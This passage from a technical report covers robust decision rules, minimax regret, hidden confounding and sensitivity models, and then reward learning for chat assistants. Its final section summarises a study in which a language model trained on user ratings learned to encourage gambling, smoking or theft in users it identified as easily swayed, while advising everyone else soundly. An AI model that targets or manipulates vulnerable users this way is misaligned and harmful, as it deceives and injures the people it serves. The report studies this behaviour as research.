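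Two alternatives subtract a reference level from each group's outcome before taking the worst case. *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* (2023) defines both for rules learned from an unrepresentative sample, but both also apply to groups. Let V_g(d) be the average outcome of group g under rule d, d₀ a baseline such as current practice, and H_g the highest average outcome that any available rule gives group g.

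max-min: maximise over d { min over g of V_g(d) }

max-min gain: maximise over d { min over g of [V_g(d) − V_g(d₀)] }

minimax regret: minimise over d { max over g of [H_g − V_g(d)] }

In the example, if the institution currently uses B, group b's gain from switching to A is −40, so max-min gain keeps B. If it currently uses A, group a's gain from switching to B is −0.1, so max-min gain keeps A. Every group's gain under the baseline is 0, so another rule can beat the baseline only if every group gains. Max-min gain therefore suits an institution that has promised to leave no group worse off, but it tends to preserve whatever the institution already does. If the baseline instead gives both groups 0, gains equal levels and max-min gain chooses A again.

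Minimax regret doesn't need an outside baseline. Under A, group a has a regret of 0 and group b has a regret of 40. Under B, the regrets are 0.1 and 0. The largest regret is 40 under A and 0.1 under B, so the rule chooses B.

The difference between levels and regrets also matters in prediction when some populations are harder to predict than others. In an example from *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022), a quantity always equals 0.1 in one population and is 0 or 1 with equal chance in another. The paper's figures correspond to a choice between guessing 0.3 and guessing 0.6 for both populations. Guessing 0.3 gives a mean squared error of 0.04 in the predictable population and 0.29 in the noisy one, while guessing 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Training against the worst case chooses 0.6, because 0.26 is less than 0.29. But no single guess can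 get the error in the noisy population below 0.25, and choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the error there by only 0.03 while raising it by 0.21 in the predictable population. Minimax regret chooses 0.3, although neither guess is better in both populations.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) applies the same correction to subgroups by subtracting each one's lowest attainable error. It also treats the recorded subgroups as examples from a larger collection, so that the model should do well in subgroups missing from the data. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) instead offsets differences in noise by comparing populations on a reward, and can use prior information.

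### Large stakes and long lists

According to *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022), researchers often prefer minimax regret because max-min rules tend to be too conservative. But one group can also determine the rule under minimax regret.

As with Cui and Han's intervals, a minimax-regret rule that does not randomize assigns treatment if the largest possible gain exceeds the largest possible loss. Across groups, the largest gain is the average gain in the group that gains most, and the largest loss is the average loss in the group that loses most.

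Suppose group c gets 1 without treatment and 4 with it, while group d gets 104 without treatment and 100 with it. Treating everyone gives d a regret of 4, and treating nobody gives c a regret of 3. The minimax-regret rule therefore treats nobody, which leaves the poorer group at 1. Group d decides the rule because its possible regret is larger, even if c makes up 90% of the population and treating everyone would raise the mean by 2.3. If outcomes are measured on a logarithmic scale instead, c's gain is about 35 times d's loss, and the rule treats everyone.

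Regret also depends on which actions are available. In the example with groups a and b, suppose the institution adds an action C that gives a 50 and b 0. Group a's best outcome is now 50, so its regret is 47.9 under A and 48 under B. Group b's regret is 40 under A, 0 under B and 50 under C. The largest regrets are 47.9 for A, 48 for B and 50 for C. The minimax-regret rule now chooses A instead of B, even though nobody receives C. The max-min rule chooses A with or without C.

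An analyst can measure each restricted rule's regret against the best unrestricted rule, as *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* does. Adding another simple rule to the list then leaves the existing regrets unchanged, though adding a new treatment can still change them.

### Three drugs and four hidden groups

*Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Langevin's 2026 study of patients with both HIV and hepatitis C, shows that these criteria can give different answers on real data. The study uses 1,232 observations from a Canadian cohort. Patients took Harvoni (332 observations), Epclusa (345) or Mavyret (68), or went untreated (487). The outcome is whether the hepatitis C virus cleared.

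A clustering algorithm used 146 variables to sort the observations into four groups of 118, 670, 81 and 363. Langevin assumes that people in the same group respond alike on average, and that the drug they got was unrelated to how they would have fared. A doctor can't collect 146 variables at every appointment. A decision tree can predict the group from blood tests and liver stiffness, but it misclassifies about 20% of patients, so the doctor has to choose a drug without being certain of the patient's group.

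If doctors knew which group each patient belonged to, they would give Mavyret to Group 1, which has 118 patients, and Harvoni to the other three groups. In Group 1, about 80% of patients clear the virus without treatment.

The Bayesian rule weights each group by how likely the patient is to belong to it and picks the drug with the highest expected cure rate. It gives Harvoni to all but two patients in the sample. The minimax-regret rule picks Epclusa because its largest shortfall from the best drug in any group is 8.6 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for Harvoni and 12.8 for Mavyret. Langevin also defines a max-min rule but doesn't report its choice. That rule would depend on the chance of clearing the virus without treatment, which doesn't affect regret because it raises a group's cure rate by the same amount under every drug.

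Epclusa isn't the best drug in any group. Harvoni is the best in Groups 2 to 4, so its largest regret comes from Group 1, as does Epclusa's. The minimax-regret rule favors Epclusa over Harvoni because of a 1.5-point advantage in a group that contains less than a tenth of the patients. Epclusa's shortfall in the other groups doesn't affect its largest regret unless it exceeds 8.6 points. Weighted by group size, Epclusa beats Harvoni only if its average shortfall in those three groups is below about 0.16 points.

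The evidence about Group 1 is also thin. None of the three drugs has a statistically significant effect there, and if the 68 Mavyret observations were spread evenly across the groups, only about seven would be in Group 1.

Langevin warns that adding other drugs to the list might displace Epclusa. Removing a drug could do the same. Without Mavyret, Harvoni's largest regret would be only 1.5 points, so the rule would switch to Harvoni if Epclusa trailed Harvoni by more than 1.5 points in any other group.

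### The lowest of several noisy estimates

So far, the group averages have mostly been known. When an analyst estimates them, the lowest estimate tends to be too low, because it usually belongs to a group with an unlucky sample.

Suppose two groups have the same true average, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The lower estimate equals the midpoint of the two minus half the gap between them. The gap averages 1.13σ, so the lower estimate is too low by about 0.56σ on average. The bias in the lowest estimate grows to 1.54σ with 10 such groups and 2.51σ with 100.

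The error σ is larger for an action that fewer people tried. Suppose both actions give every group a true average of 50, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 20. In a large group, 400 people tried each action. In a small group, 100 people tried A and 4 tried B. The standard errors in the large and small groups are then 1 and 2 for A, and 1 and 10 for B. The lower of the two group estimates averages 49.1 for A and 46.0 for B, so B looks about 3 points worse although the actions are equally good.

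More groups make this worse. With ten groups, each with 80 people who tried A and 20 who tried B, the lowest estimate averages 46.6 for A and 43.1 for B, so the max-min rule chooses A nearly nine times in ten. Even if B were 3 points better in every group, its lowest estimate would still be slightly below A's on average. An institution that then gives everyone A collects no more data on B, so a later analysis would have the same problem. Luong and colleagues' method also penalises actions with little data, but the analyst sets that penalty on purpose.

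The estimated tail average is biased upward in small samples, as in Fan and colleagues' simulations, whereas the estimate for the worst group is biased downward when groups are small. With a sample of one person, the tail average is that person's outcome, which on average equals the population mean.

### Giving small groups less influence

The simplest fix is a minimum group size. Langevin suggests either setting a minimum size for each estimated group or dropping treatments that only a small part of the sample received. The tail average already has a minimum size. Suppose group a in the first example makes up 10% of the population and everyone in a group gets the same outcome. The worst-off 20% then consist of all of a and a ninth of b, and their average is 6.05 under A and 26 under B. The tail average chooses B once the share α is even slightly above 10%. Setting a minimum size means assuming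 that smaller groups need no protection of their own, and the institution may have intended the opposite.

Shrinkage keeps every group but pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average. Let D be the standard deviation of the true group averages and σ the standard error of one group's estimate. The group's own estimate gets the weight D²/(D² + σ²), and the overall average gets the rest. In the small group above, suppose the four people who tried B average 36, the overall average under B is 50, and D is 5. With a standard error of 10, the weight is 0.2 and the shrunken estimate is 47.2. For A, which 100 people tried, the weight is 0.86.

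Shrinkage assumes that the groups resemble one another, so that an extreme estimate is probably due to chance. If the small group's true average under B is 36, shrinkage hides most of the problem until there are more data. It also reverses the bias in the lowest estimate, which now tends to be above the lowest true average because shrunken estimates are less spread out than true averages.

With only two actions, using regret removes the penalty on the less-tried action, because each group's regrets come from the same estimated difference between A and B. A symmetric error in that difference is equally likely to favour either action. But the group with the noisiest estimates still tends to have the largest estimated regrets, and so the most influence on the choice. Regret also gives equal weight to a point lost by any group, however well off that group is.

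### Outliers and wrong labels

Distributionally robust methods give more weight to the cases with the worst results, some of which are data errors. If a share ε of records wrongly show very low outcomes, they make up a share ε/α of the tail, the worst α share of outcomes. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, a fifth of the tail is errors.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed this problem in prediction by training a small neural network on 5,049 records from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend within two years. Training on the tail or with a chi-squared set gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and in the worst of four demographic groups. Accuracy also jumped up and down during training, although the loss fell steadily.

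Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 records that the ordinary model fitted worst, retrained it, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining records, the robust methods became accurate and stable. This alone doesn't show that the removed records were errors, because they would also include people who are hard to predict. In a test that gives stronger evidence, they flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data at random, and ordinary training got only slightly worse while the robust methods got much worse.

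Their remedy, trimming, drops the share ε of cases with the highest loss in each training step and applies the robust objective to the rest. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. In CelebA, a set of photographs, the model predicts whether a person has blond hair, and in CivilComments, a set of online comments, it predicts whether a comment is toxic.

| Data | Ordinary training | Tail objective | Tail objective with trimming |
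|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Trimming improved worst-group accuracy in all three datasets, while the tail objective without trimming helped only on CelebA. On that dataset, the untrimmed objective lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. Zhai and colleagues chose the models and settings using validation data with group labels, which analysts won't have if they are using these methods because they lack labels. They tried several ways of choosing without group labels and found none satisfactory.

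When comparing decision rules, trimming assumes that the lowest outcomes are more likely to be errors than real outcomes for people in trouble. In the earlier comparison of rules P and Q for ten people, P gave one person 0 and Q gave nobody less than 4. If the analyst trims the lowest tenth under each rule, P is better at every remaining rank. Trimming is right if the 0 is a typing error, but if it is real, trimming removes the person the objective was meant to protect. Nobody can tell which from the outcomes alone, so someone has to check the records.

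Later methods also discount suspicious records. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) proposes a smoother form of robustness that doesn't take a strict worst case. This form still tends to overweight outliers, so the paper adds a filter that drops the worst-fitting share ε of records.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) separates errors in the training data from later changes in the population. Li and colleagues argue that a method should reduce to ordinary outlier-resistant learning when the population won't change, and to ordinary robust learning when the data contain no errors. Many earlier methods fail at least one of these tests. Li and colleagues also measure the distance between populations by optimal transport rather than use the tail set, because the tail set can magnify the effect of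 outliers.

For models that use a weighted sum of the features and a suitable convex loss, the worst case then equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The algorithm minimises this sum, using estimates of the averages that tolerate a share ε of arbitrary records. The error in the worst-case objective is at most proportional to √ε, so quadrupling the share of bad records doubles the bound. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

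### When the tail is too small

Even with perfect data, a small α or a large radius can make a rule too cautious. Suppose a treatment raises the average outcome by 1 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, and outcomes are normally distributed. The treatment raises the average of the worst-off quarter by 0.36 and that of the worst-off tenth by 0.12, but lowers the average of the worst-off twentieth by 0.03 and that of the worst-off hundredth by 0.33. An institution that moves α from 0.10 to 0.05 would withhold this treatment, even though it raises the average by one untreated standard deviation. With normal outcomes, the rule rejects any treatment that increases the spread once α is small enough, however much the treatment raises the mean. A KL set that lets the outcomes shift has the same effect when its radius is large enough, and rejects this treatment once the radius exceeds 2.

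The guarantee for hidden groups covers the smallest group only if α is no larger than that group's share. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, the smallest group's share was about 0.8%, but the methods with trimming did best for the worst group at α = 0.25. Average accuracy tended to fall as α shrank.

Bad labels may explain much of this. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the CelebA data are outliers. If all of these had the highest losses, they would make up more than 60% of the tail at α = 0.008 and only 2% at α = 0.25.

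### When a model fits every record

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that training on the worst group needs strong regularisation. This is because a large neural network can fit every training case almost perfectly, which brings both the average loss and the worst group's loss close to zero. Giving a group ten times the weight then barely changes the model, because it multiplies a loss of almost zero by ten. The same model can still do badly for that group on new cases.

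Regularisation, such as penalising large model weights or stopping training early, forces the model to make some errors, and the group weights affect where. The model usually fits the training data less well as a result.

Decision rules, such as short decision trees, are usually too simple to match every person's label, so the weights matter. But the models used to choose the rule can be flexible enough to fit the data exactly. Mandal, for example, fits the outcome model under the least favourable reweighting of the data. If that model is a network large enough to reproduce every recorded outcome, the reweighting has almost no effect, and the estimates for a small group are no better than those from ordinary training. An analyst can check for this by comparing the model's training and held-out errors separately for each group.

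## Hidden confounding

The methods so far guard against a low tail, an unlucky subgroup or a change of population, but they all start from an estimate, based on the records, of how people fare with and without treatment. If an unrecorded factor influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared, that estimate is wrong, and protecting subgroups does not correct it.

### A treatment that helps everyone and looks harmful

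In the earlier hospital example, doctors treated 80% of the severe half of patients and 20% of the mild half. Suppose that nobody recorded severity and that the patients' records are otherwise alike. The outcome is now survival, which treatment raises from 50% to 60% for severe patients and from 90% to 92% for mild ones.

Most treated patients were severe, so only 66.4% of them survived (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 92). Most untreated patients were mild, and 82% of them survived. The treatment therefore appears to lower survival by 15.6 points, although treating everyone instead of no one would raise it from 70% to 76%. If the hospital acts on this comparison and stops treating patients, survival falls from 74.2% under the doctors' own decisions to 70%, which means 42 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

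None of the robust objectives prevents this. With yes-or-no outcomes, neither the tail average nor an adversary that reweights outcomes reverses the order of the two actions. Mandal's adversary reweights only the features, which are the same for everyone here, so it has no effect.

The guarantee for hidden groups also fails. According to the records, 64% of the worst-off half of patients would survive without treatment, so the analyst would promise a survival rate of at least 64% to any group that makes up half of the population. The severe patients are such a group, but only 50% of them survive.

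Mandal concedes that with an unmeasured confounder, the ambiguity set surrounds an incorrect estimate and the method hedges against "the wrong neighbourhood", but he adds that robust methods still provide some resilience. In the hospital, a KL set with a radius of 0.05 is wide enough to include the true survival rates under both actions, so the guarantee about average survival would hold, but the robust rule would still choose the wrong action.

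### What RISE assumes and what its simulations test

If the hospital had severity (S) in its training data and lacked it only at the bedside, RISE would compare the lowest cell under each action, 60% against 50%, and recommend treatment. But RISE assumes no unmeasured confounders beyond X and S, and this hospital's training data lack S.

Tan and colleagues test two violations in their appendix, using the simulation in which S influences who gets treated. For overlap, they double how strongly the features and S affect treatment. Nearly everyone's probability of treatment still lies between about 15% and 95%, so this is a mild test of overlap, which fails when some people are almost never treated.

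The RISE experiment on hidden confounding adds random noise to one feature, X₁. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 and X₁ ranges from 0 to 1, so the noise hides nearly all the information in X₁. With a binary S, the results are nearly identical with and without the noise. In both cases, RISE has a value of 17.4 and an average of 22.1 for the vulnerable group.

This is little evidence about stronger confounding. Over its whole range, X₁ changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.8, whereas severity in the hospital changes them by a factor of 16. The simulation is also an easy test because, under its outcome formula, action −1 has the better worst case at every value of the features. The correct RISE rule therefore gives −1 to everyone, so hiding a feature can't do much harm.

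### Limiting how much a hidden factor can matter

Without any assumption about the hidden factor, the records say almost nothing about a treatment's effect. The marginal sensitivity model, which dates from 2006 and is due to a different Tan, assumes a limit. Let e(x) be the probability of treatment given the recorded features and e(x, u) the probability given the hidden factor u as well. For a chosen Λ of at least 1,

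1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

At Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding. In the hospital, half of all patients got the treatment, so the odds of treatment given the records are 1. The odds were 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones, so the model holds only if Λ is at least 4.

The limit on the odds produces a range for each survival rate. Take the rate if everyone were treated. The records give it for the half who were treated, 66.4%. The other half would have fared differently, but the model says that their outcomes are a reweighted version of the treated patients' outcomes, with weights between 1/Λ and Λ. In the worst case, their average is

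(1/Λ) × (average of the treated) + (1 − 1/Λ) × (tail average of the treated at share 1/(1 + Λ))

At Λ = 4 the tail is the worst-off fifth of treated patients, all of whom died, so this comes to 16.6%. Averaging the two halves gives 41.5%. The best case uses the top fifth instead.

| Λ | Survival if all are treated | Survival if none are treated | Effect of treatment, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
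| 1 | 66.4% | 82.0% | −15.6 |
| 1.5 | 58.0% to 72.0% | 77.5% to 85.0% | −27.0 to −5.5 |
| 2 | 49.8% to 74.8% | 73.0% to 86.5% | −36.7 to +1.8 |
| 4 | 41.5% to 79.0% | 55.0% to 88.8% | −47.3 to +24.0 |
| Truth | 76% | 70% | +6 |

An analyst who picked Λ = 1.5 would conclude with some confidence that the treatment kills people. The range first includes zero at about Λ = 1.87. More patients would not narrow any of these ranges, because their width comes from what the records leave out.

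### Doing no worse than a baseline

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, were early to build a learning method on this model. It works like the max-min gain rule, with a baseline d₀ such as treating nobody or following a clinical guideline, but takes the worst case over the possible confounding instead of over groups:

minimise over d { max over permitted weights of [V(d₀) − V(d)] }

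The adversary chooses each past patient's weight. Ordinary inverse-propensity weighting gives a treated patient in the hospital a weight of 2. At Λ = 4, the adversary can set that weight anywhere from 1.25 to 5, and these limits happen to be the correct weights for severe and mild patients, respectively. The weights are rescaled to a fixed total within each treatment group, so a hidden factor that raised or lowered them all in proportion would have no effect.

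For a fixed rule, finding the worst weights is quick. The algorithm sorts the patients in each treatment group by how much they count against the rule, gives the highest permitted weight to everyone past a cut-off and the lowest to the rest, and searches for the cut-off that is worst for the rule. It then adjusts the rule to perform better under those weights and repeats. The search for a rule can stop at a local optimum, so Kallus and Zhou restart it from 15 random points.

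If Λ is large enough and the baseline is among the allowed rules, the learned rule does no worse than the baseline, apart from an error that shrinks like 1/√n. The baseline scores 0, so a learned rule that scores well below 0 must be better. An optional second limit caps the total change in the weights, for cases where the hidden factor affected only a few people.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on hormone replacement therapy, using data from the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study. In its observational part, women who took hormones had 40% to 50% less heart disease. The parallel randomised trial stopped its hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously more common there. Kallus and Zhou learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational part and evaluated the rules on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus a hypothetical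 0.5 to 1.5 points for treated women to represent the therapy's other benefits.

With a bonus of roughly 0.7 to 1, rules that assumed no hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the robust rule did better than treating nobody at moderate values of Λ. With a smaller bonus, the robust rule mostly treated nobody, which was probably right. With a larger bonus, treatment helped almost everyone, and ordinary weighting beat the robust rule, which kept defaulting to the baseline.

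The hospital has that last problem. At Λ = 4, treating everyone could be 47 points worse than treating nobody, so the method keeps a baseline of no treatment. If the baseline is to treat everyone, stopping treatment could be 24 points worse, so the method keeps that baseline too. Like max-min gain across groups, it tends to preserve the baseline, even if that means withholding a treatment that helps everyone.

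### Tighter ranges and two criteria

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, (a different Jin from the co-author of Egami) argue that the 2018 method is more cautious than the model requires. Its weights only have to balance across a whole treatment group, so the adversary can use combinations that no hidden factor could produce among people with the same features. Their own ranges hold separately at each x, like those in the table above, and they offer two criteria:

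max-min welfare: treat if the lowest possible outcome with treatment is above the lowest possible outcome without it

max-min improvement: treat if the lowest possible outcome with treatment is above the highest possible outcome without it

The second is the baseline approach, with treating nobody as the baseline. For the hospital at Λ = 4, both withhold treatment, because 41.5% is below 55% and 88.8%.

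Estimating the ranges requires only a few quantities: the probability of treatment, two quantiles of the outcome at levels 1/(1 + Λ) and Λ/(1 + Λ), and the averages on either side of them. Jin and colleagues build doubly robust scores from these, with the same benefits as for the mean, including the usual √(v/n) rate for regret. But this regret measures the distance to the rule with the best worst-case value, which may be far from the best rule.

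In the simulation, the true Λ was 4.48 and each sample had 2,000 people. The rule that assumed no confounding treated 95% of them. As the assumed Λ grew, the 2018 method cut treatment steeply and the improvement rule cut it gradually. The improvement rule had the highest true value at an assumed Λ of about 2.7. It did better than the welfare rule when the assumed Λ was below 4.48 and worse when it was above.

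The simulation's design favours caution, though. The hidden factor raised both the outcome and the chance of treatment, which made the treatment look better than it was. By the simulation's formula, only about 59% of people gain from treatment, so treating fewer than 95% was bound to help at first. In the hospital, the hidden factor makes the treatment look worse than it is, and the same caution does not correct that error.

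Jin and colleagues also applied the method to data from the JTPA job training trial and Head Start, the US preschool programme. In the JTPA trial, about 23% of people did not follow the random offer of training, so the analysis uses actual participation rather than the offer. The ordinary learned rule assigned training to nearly everyone, while the robust rule with a larger Λ mostly selected people with more education and low earlier earnings. For Head Start, the ordinary rule enrolled no children, while the robust rule favoured those with lower family incomes and less educated mothers. That fits the programme's purpose, but the application can't show which rule is better because there is no record of how the children would have fared under either.

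The option of leaving the decision to the people who have the private information deserves more attention than an appendix. In the hospital, the survival rate under the doctors' own choices is known exactly (74.2%) without any assumption about Λ. At Λ = 4, this is higher than the worst-case survival rate of any rule based on the records. It is also higher than the true survival rate if nobody were treated, but lower than the true rate if everyone were.

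### When the sample is biased instead

*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, the 2023 paper that defined max-min gain, deals with a different hidden factor, one that influenced who joined a trial. The trial assigned treatment at random, so the comparison within it is sound. The paper assumes that, among people with the same features, hidden factors changed the chance of joining by at most a factor of Γ in either direction.

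This is a less dangerous problem. Suppose the hospital ran a trial in which 80% of the volunteers were severe. Survival would be 66.4% with treatment and 58% without, so the estimated gain would be 8.4 points instead of 6. The trial could not make the treatment look harmful, because both groups benefit from it and so any mix of them would too.

When some people lose, the mix matters, and the worst case over it again involves a tail. Write L₁(x) and L₀(x) for the tail averages of outcomes with and without treatment among people with features x, at share 1/(Γ + 1). The max-min rule treats if

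τ(x) + (Γ − 1) × [L₁(x) − L₀(x)] ≥ 0

*Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection* states this equivalently in terms of the average above the cut-off. At Γ = 1, only the average gain counts. In the first table of this report, treatment gives 2, 5, 9, 14 or 20 and no treatment gives 7, 8, 9, 10 or 11. If the five outcomes in each case are equally common, the average gain is 1. At Γ = 1.25, the tail is the lowest 44%. Treatment lowers the tail average by 3.6, and the rule still assigns treatment because 1 − 0.25 × 3.6 = 0.1 is positive. At Γ = 1.5, the tail is the lowest 40%. Treatment lowers the tail average by 4, and the rule withholds treatment because 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 is negative.

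Robustness to biased sampling can lead to more treatment. If the treatment were the option with outcomes between 7 and 11, the rule at Γ = 1.5 would treat everyone despite an average effect of −1. The max-min gain and minimax-regret rules also depend on both τ(x) and the tails, and the paper gives a formula for each.

### Instruments and proxy variables

Bounds like these accept the bias and limit its size. The alternative is to find extra data that remove it.

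An instrument is something that changes who gets treated, has no other effect on the outcome and is unrelated to the hidden factors, such as the random offer in the JTPA trial. Suppose a specialist nurse is on duty on randomly chosen days, and on those days doctors treat 90% of severe patients instead of 80%, and 50% of mild patients instead of 20%. The nurse does nothing else that affects survival. Treatment rises by 20 percentage points overall and survival by 0.8, so the estimated gain per extra treated patient is 0.8/20, or 4 percentage points, which has the right sign even though nobody recorded severity.

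The figure is 4 rather than 6 because it describes only the patients whose treatment depended on the nurse, three quarters of whom are mild. Jin and colleagues stress this weakness of yes-or-no instruments. An institution can't identify such people in advance, and another instrument would affect the treatment of different people. The approach also needs a lot of data. The hospital would need about 47,000 patients on each kind of day to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points.

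A richer instrument can recover the average effect for everyone. Economists rank people with the same features by how much encouragement they need to take a treatment, from 0 for the least to 1 for the most. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among people at one point on this scale, and averaging it over the whole scale gives τ(x). This requires an instrument that varies enough to change whether people take the treatment at every point on the scale, and few instruments vary that much.

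Burgh and Melo combine this approach with the tail average and other risk-averse objectives. They sort the closest earlier work by whether it allows people to select into treatment for unrecorded reasons and whether it focuses on the low end of outcomes, and find none that does both. But their tail average ranks people by expected outcome given the recorded features, so it equals the plain mean in the hospital example, where all patients share the same features. With a good enough instrument, the rule would correctly treat everyone, but without considering how the severe patients fare.

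Tan and colleagues mention that RISE could be extended to hidden confounders using instruments or negative controls, also called proxy variables. A proxy is a recorded variable that is related to the hidden factor. Suppose the notes record breathlessness for 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Comparing treated and untreated patients within each breathlessness group, then averaging, changes the apparent effect from −15.6 points to −9.9. Most of the bias remains because the proxy is noisy.

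A second proxy can remove the remaining bias. Suppose the hospital also knows who arrived by ambulance, which is more common among severe patients but, among equally severe patients, affects neither survival nor the note about breathlessness. The analyst assigns one score to patients with the note and another to those without, choosing the scores so that the average score of treated patients equals their survival rate, both among those who came by ambulance and among those who didn't. The scores are 49 and 103, which need not be possible survival rates. Half of all patients have the note, so the average score over all patients is 76, matching the true survival rate of 76% with treatment. The same steps for the untreated give 70%.

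Proxies must meet strict conditions on how they relate to the other variables, and the data can't confirm that they do. An analyst who uses them no longer has to assume that no factor is hidden, but must instead make assumptions about how the hidden factor affects what is observed. This may be worthwhile in a hospital, where doctors can say what the notes reflect.

### Choosing Λ

The analyst cannot estimate Λ from the data because the hidden factor was not recorded. The usual method is to drop one recorded feature at a time, see how much the odds of treatment change, and ask whether a hidden factor could matter as much. In the hormone data, Kallus and Zhou found changes of up to about 1.2 for most features, with age among the exceptions. They consider 1.2 a reasonable limit for someone who believes that no hidden factor could matter as much as age.

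The procedure relies heavily on that belief. A hospital that recorded age, sex and blood pressure but not severity could follow it, find small changes and settle on 1.2 when the true value is 4.

They also suggest learning a rule for each of several values of Λ and plotting each rule's worst case as the true confounding varies. In the hormone data, a rule learned at Λ = 1.05 could do considerable harm if the true value were 1.1 or 1.2. A rule learned at 1.14 stayed safe up to 1.2 and lost little if there was less confounding than that.

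Jin and colleagues calibrate Λ in the JTPA data against an instrument, the random offer. They raise Λ until, for 80% of people, the sensitivity model's lower bound is no higher than the instrument's. This gives 2.5 for the improvement rule and 4.5 for the welfare rule. The trial had one amount of hidden confounding, so getting two values suggests that the procedure measures something else. An instrument that changes few people's treatment gives wide bounds, and matching them requires a large Λ even if the confounding is weak.

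Analysts should also be careful when borrowing a limit from another study, because sensitivity models define it differently. Rosenbaum's older model directly compares the treatment odds of two people with the same recorded features. The hospital needs a limit of 16 under that model, because the odds were 4 for a severe patient and 1/4 for a mild one. Kallus and Zhou state the marginal model in terms of the potential outcome instead of the hidden factor. Severity only partly predicts survival, so the hospital needs a limit of just 2.3 under their definition.

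The most useful number for an institution is probably the value of Λ at which the decision changes, which is 1.87 in the hospital. A doctor can't say what Λ is but can judge whether some unrecorded feature of the patients could have doubled the odds of treatment, and any doctor in this hospital would say that it could.

### Hidden confounding and unknown subgroups together

None of the methods above protects against both problems. The sensitivity methods take the worst case over the hidden factor's influence on treatment but then use an average, while Burgh and Melo's objective ignores differences among people with the same features. Mandal suggests, as future work, an ambiguity set that covers both bounded confounding and a changed mix of features.

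For a yes-or-no outcome, an analyst can already combine the two by hand, because the tail average depends only on the death rate. At Λ = 4, up to 58.5% of the hospital's patients could die if all were treated, and up to 45% if none were. In those worst cases, the worst-off half would have a survival rate of 0% with treatment and 10% without. Both figures are valid lower bounds for the severe patients, whose true survival rates are 60% and 50%, but they are far too weak to guide a decision. A max-min rule based on them would still withhold the treatment.

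## Language models trained on average approval

The hospital at least recorded who survived. Companies that train chat assistants mostly record which reply somebody liked.

A chat assistant is also a decision rule. The features X are the conversation so far and anything the product has stored about the user, and the action is the reply. The attribute S describes the user, such as how easily influenced they are, what they want from an answer, and which dialect they speak. Nobody records S, but X contains some information about it because people reveal a good deal about themselves in how they write.

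### One reward for everyone

In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies to the same prompt x. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each reply y a number r(x, y), so that the share of people who prefer reply A to reply B is close to

exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to raise the average reward of its replies, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

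maximise over π { E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) }

Here π is the model's probability of giving each reply, π₀ is the same for the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty.

This procedure doesn't take into account who made each comparison. Suppose 80% of people choose response A over response B nine times in ten, and the other 20% choose B nine times in ten. Then 74% of the pooled comparisons favour A, so the reward of A is about 1.05 higher than that of B. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by about 35,000. The assistant then gives almost everyone A, including the 20% who usually prefer B. More data would not help, because r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the same for everyone who sends prompt x.

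The pooled reward is also closer to a vote than to an average of people's rewards. If 60% of people choose A over B nine times in ten and the other 40% choose B 999 times in 1,000, A still wins 54% of the comparisons, so the pooled reward favours A. Averaging the two groups' own rewards would favour B by a wide margin, because the second group's preference is much stronger.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a group loses at least a constant times ε(1 − η) compared with having a model tuned to that group alone, where η is the group's share of the people giving feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. They also trained single reward models on comparisons from two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers of users, the reward model predicted the two groups' choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered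 the second by 10 to 1, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A developer could easily miss this, because if the test data had the same 10-to-1 mix as the training data, overall accuracy would be about 69%, the same as with equal groups.

### When a few users approve of harm

Opposed tastes are the milder problem. Some people give high ratings to replies that are bad for them.

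Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, smoking or theft. A second language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, then retrained the chatbot on them.

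Some simulated users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded replies that encouraged their habits, while the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the trained chatbot encouraged those users' habits and gave everyone else proper advice.

At first, each user came with a short profile, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or overdependent. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with less obvious clues, in populations where half the users were gameable. When the only difference was a favourite colour, the chatbot learned to treat users who liked red as gameable. When the two kinds of user started with identical information and differed only in how they reacted during the conversation, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of conversations with other users.

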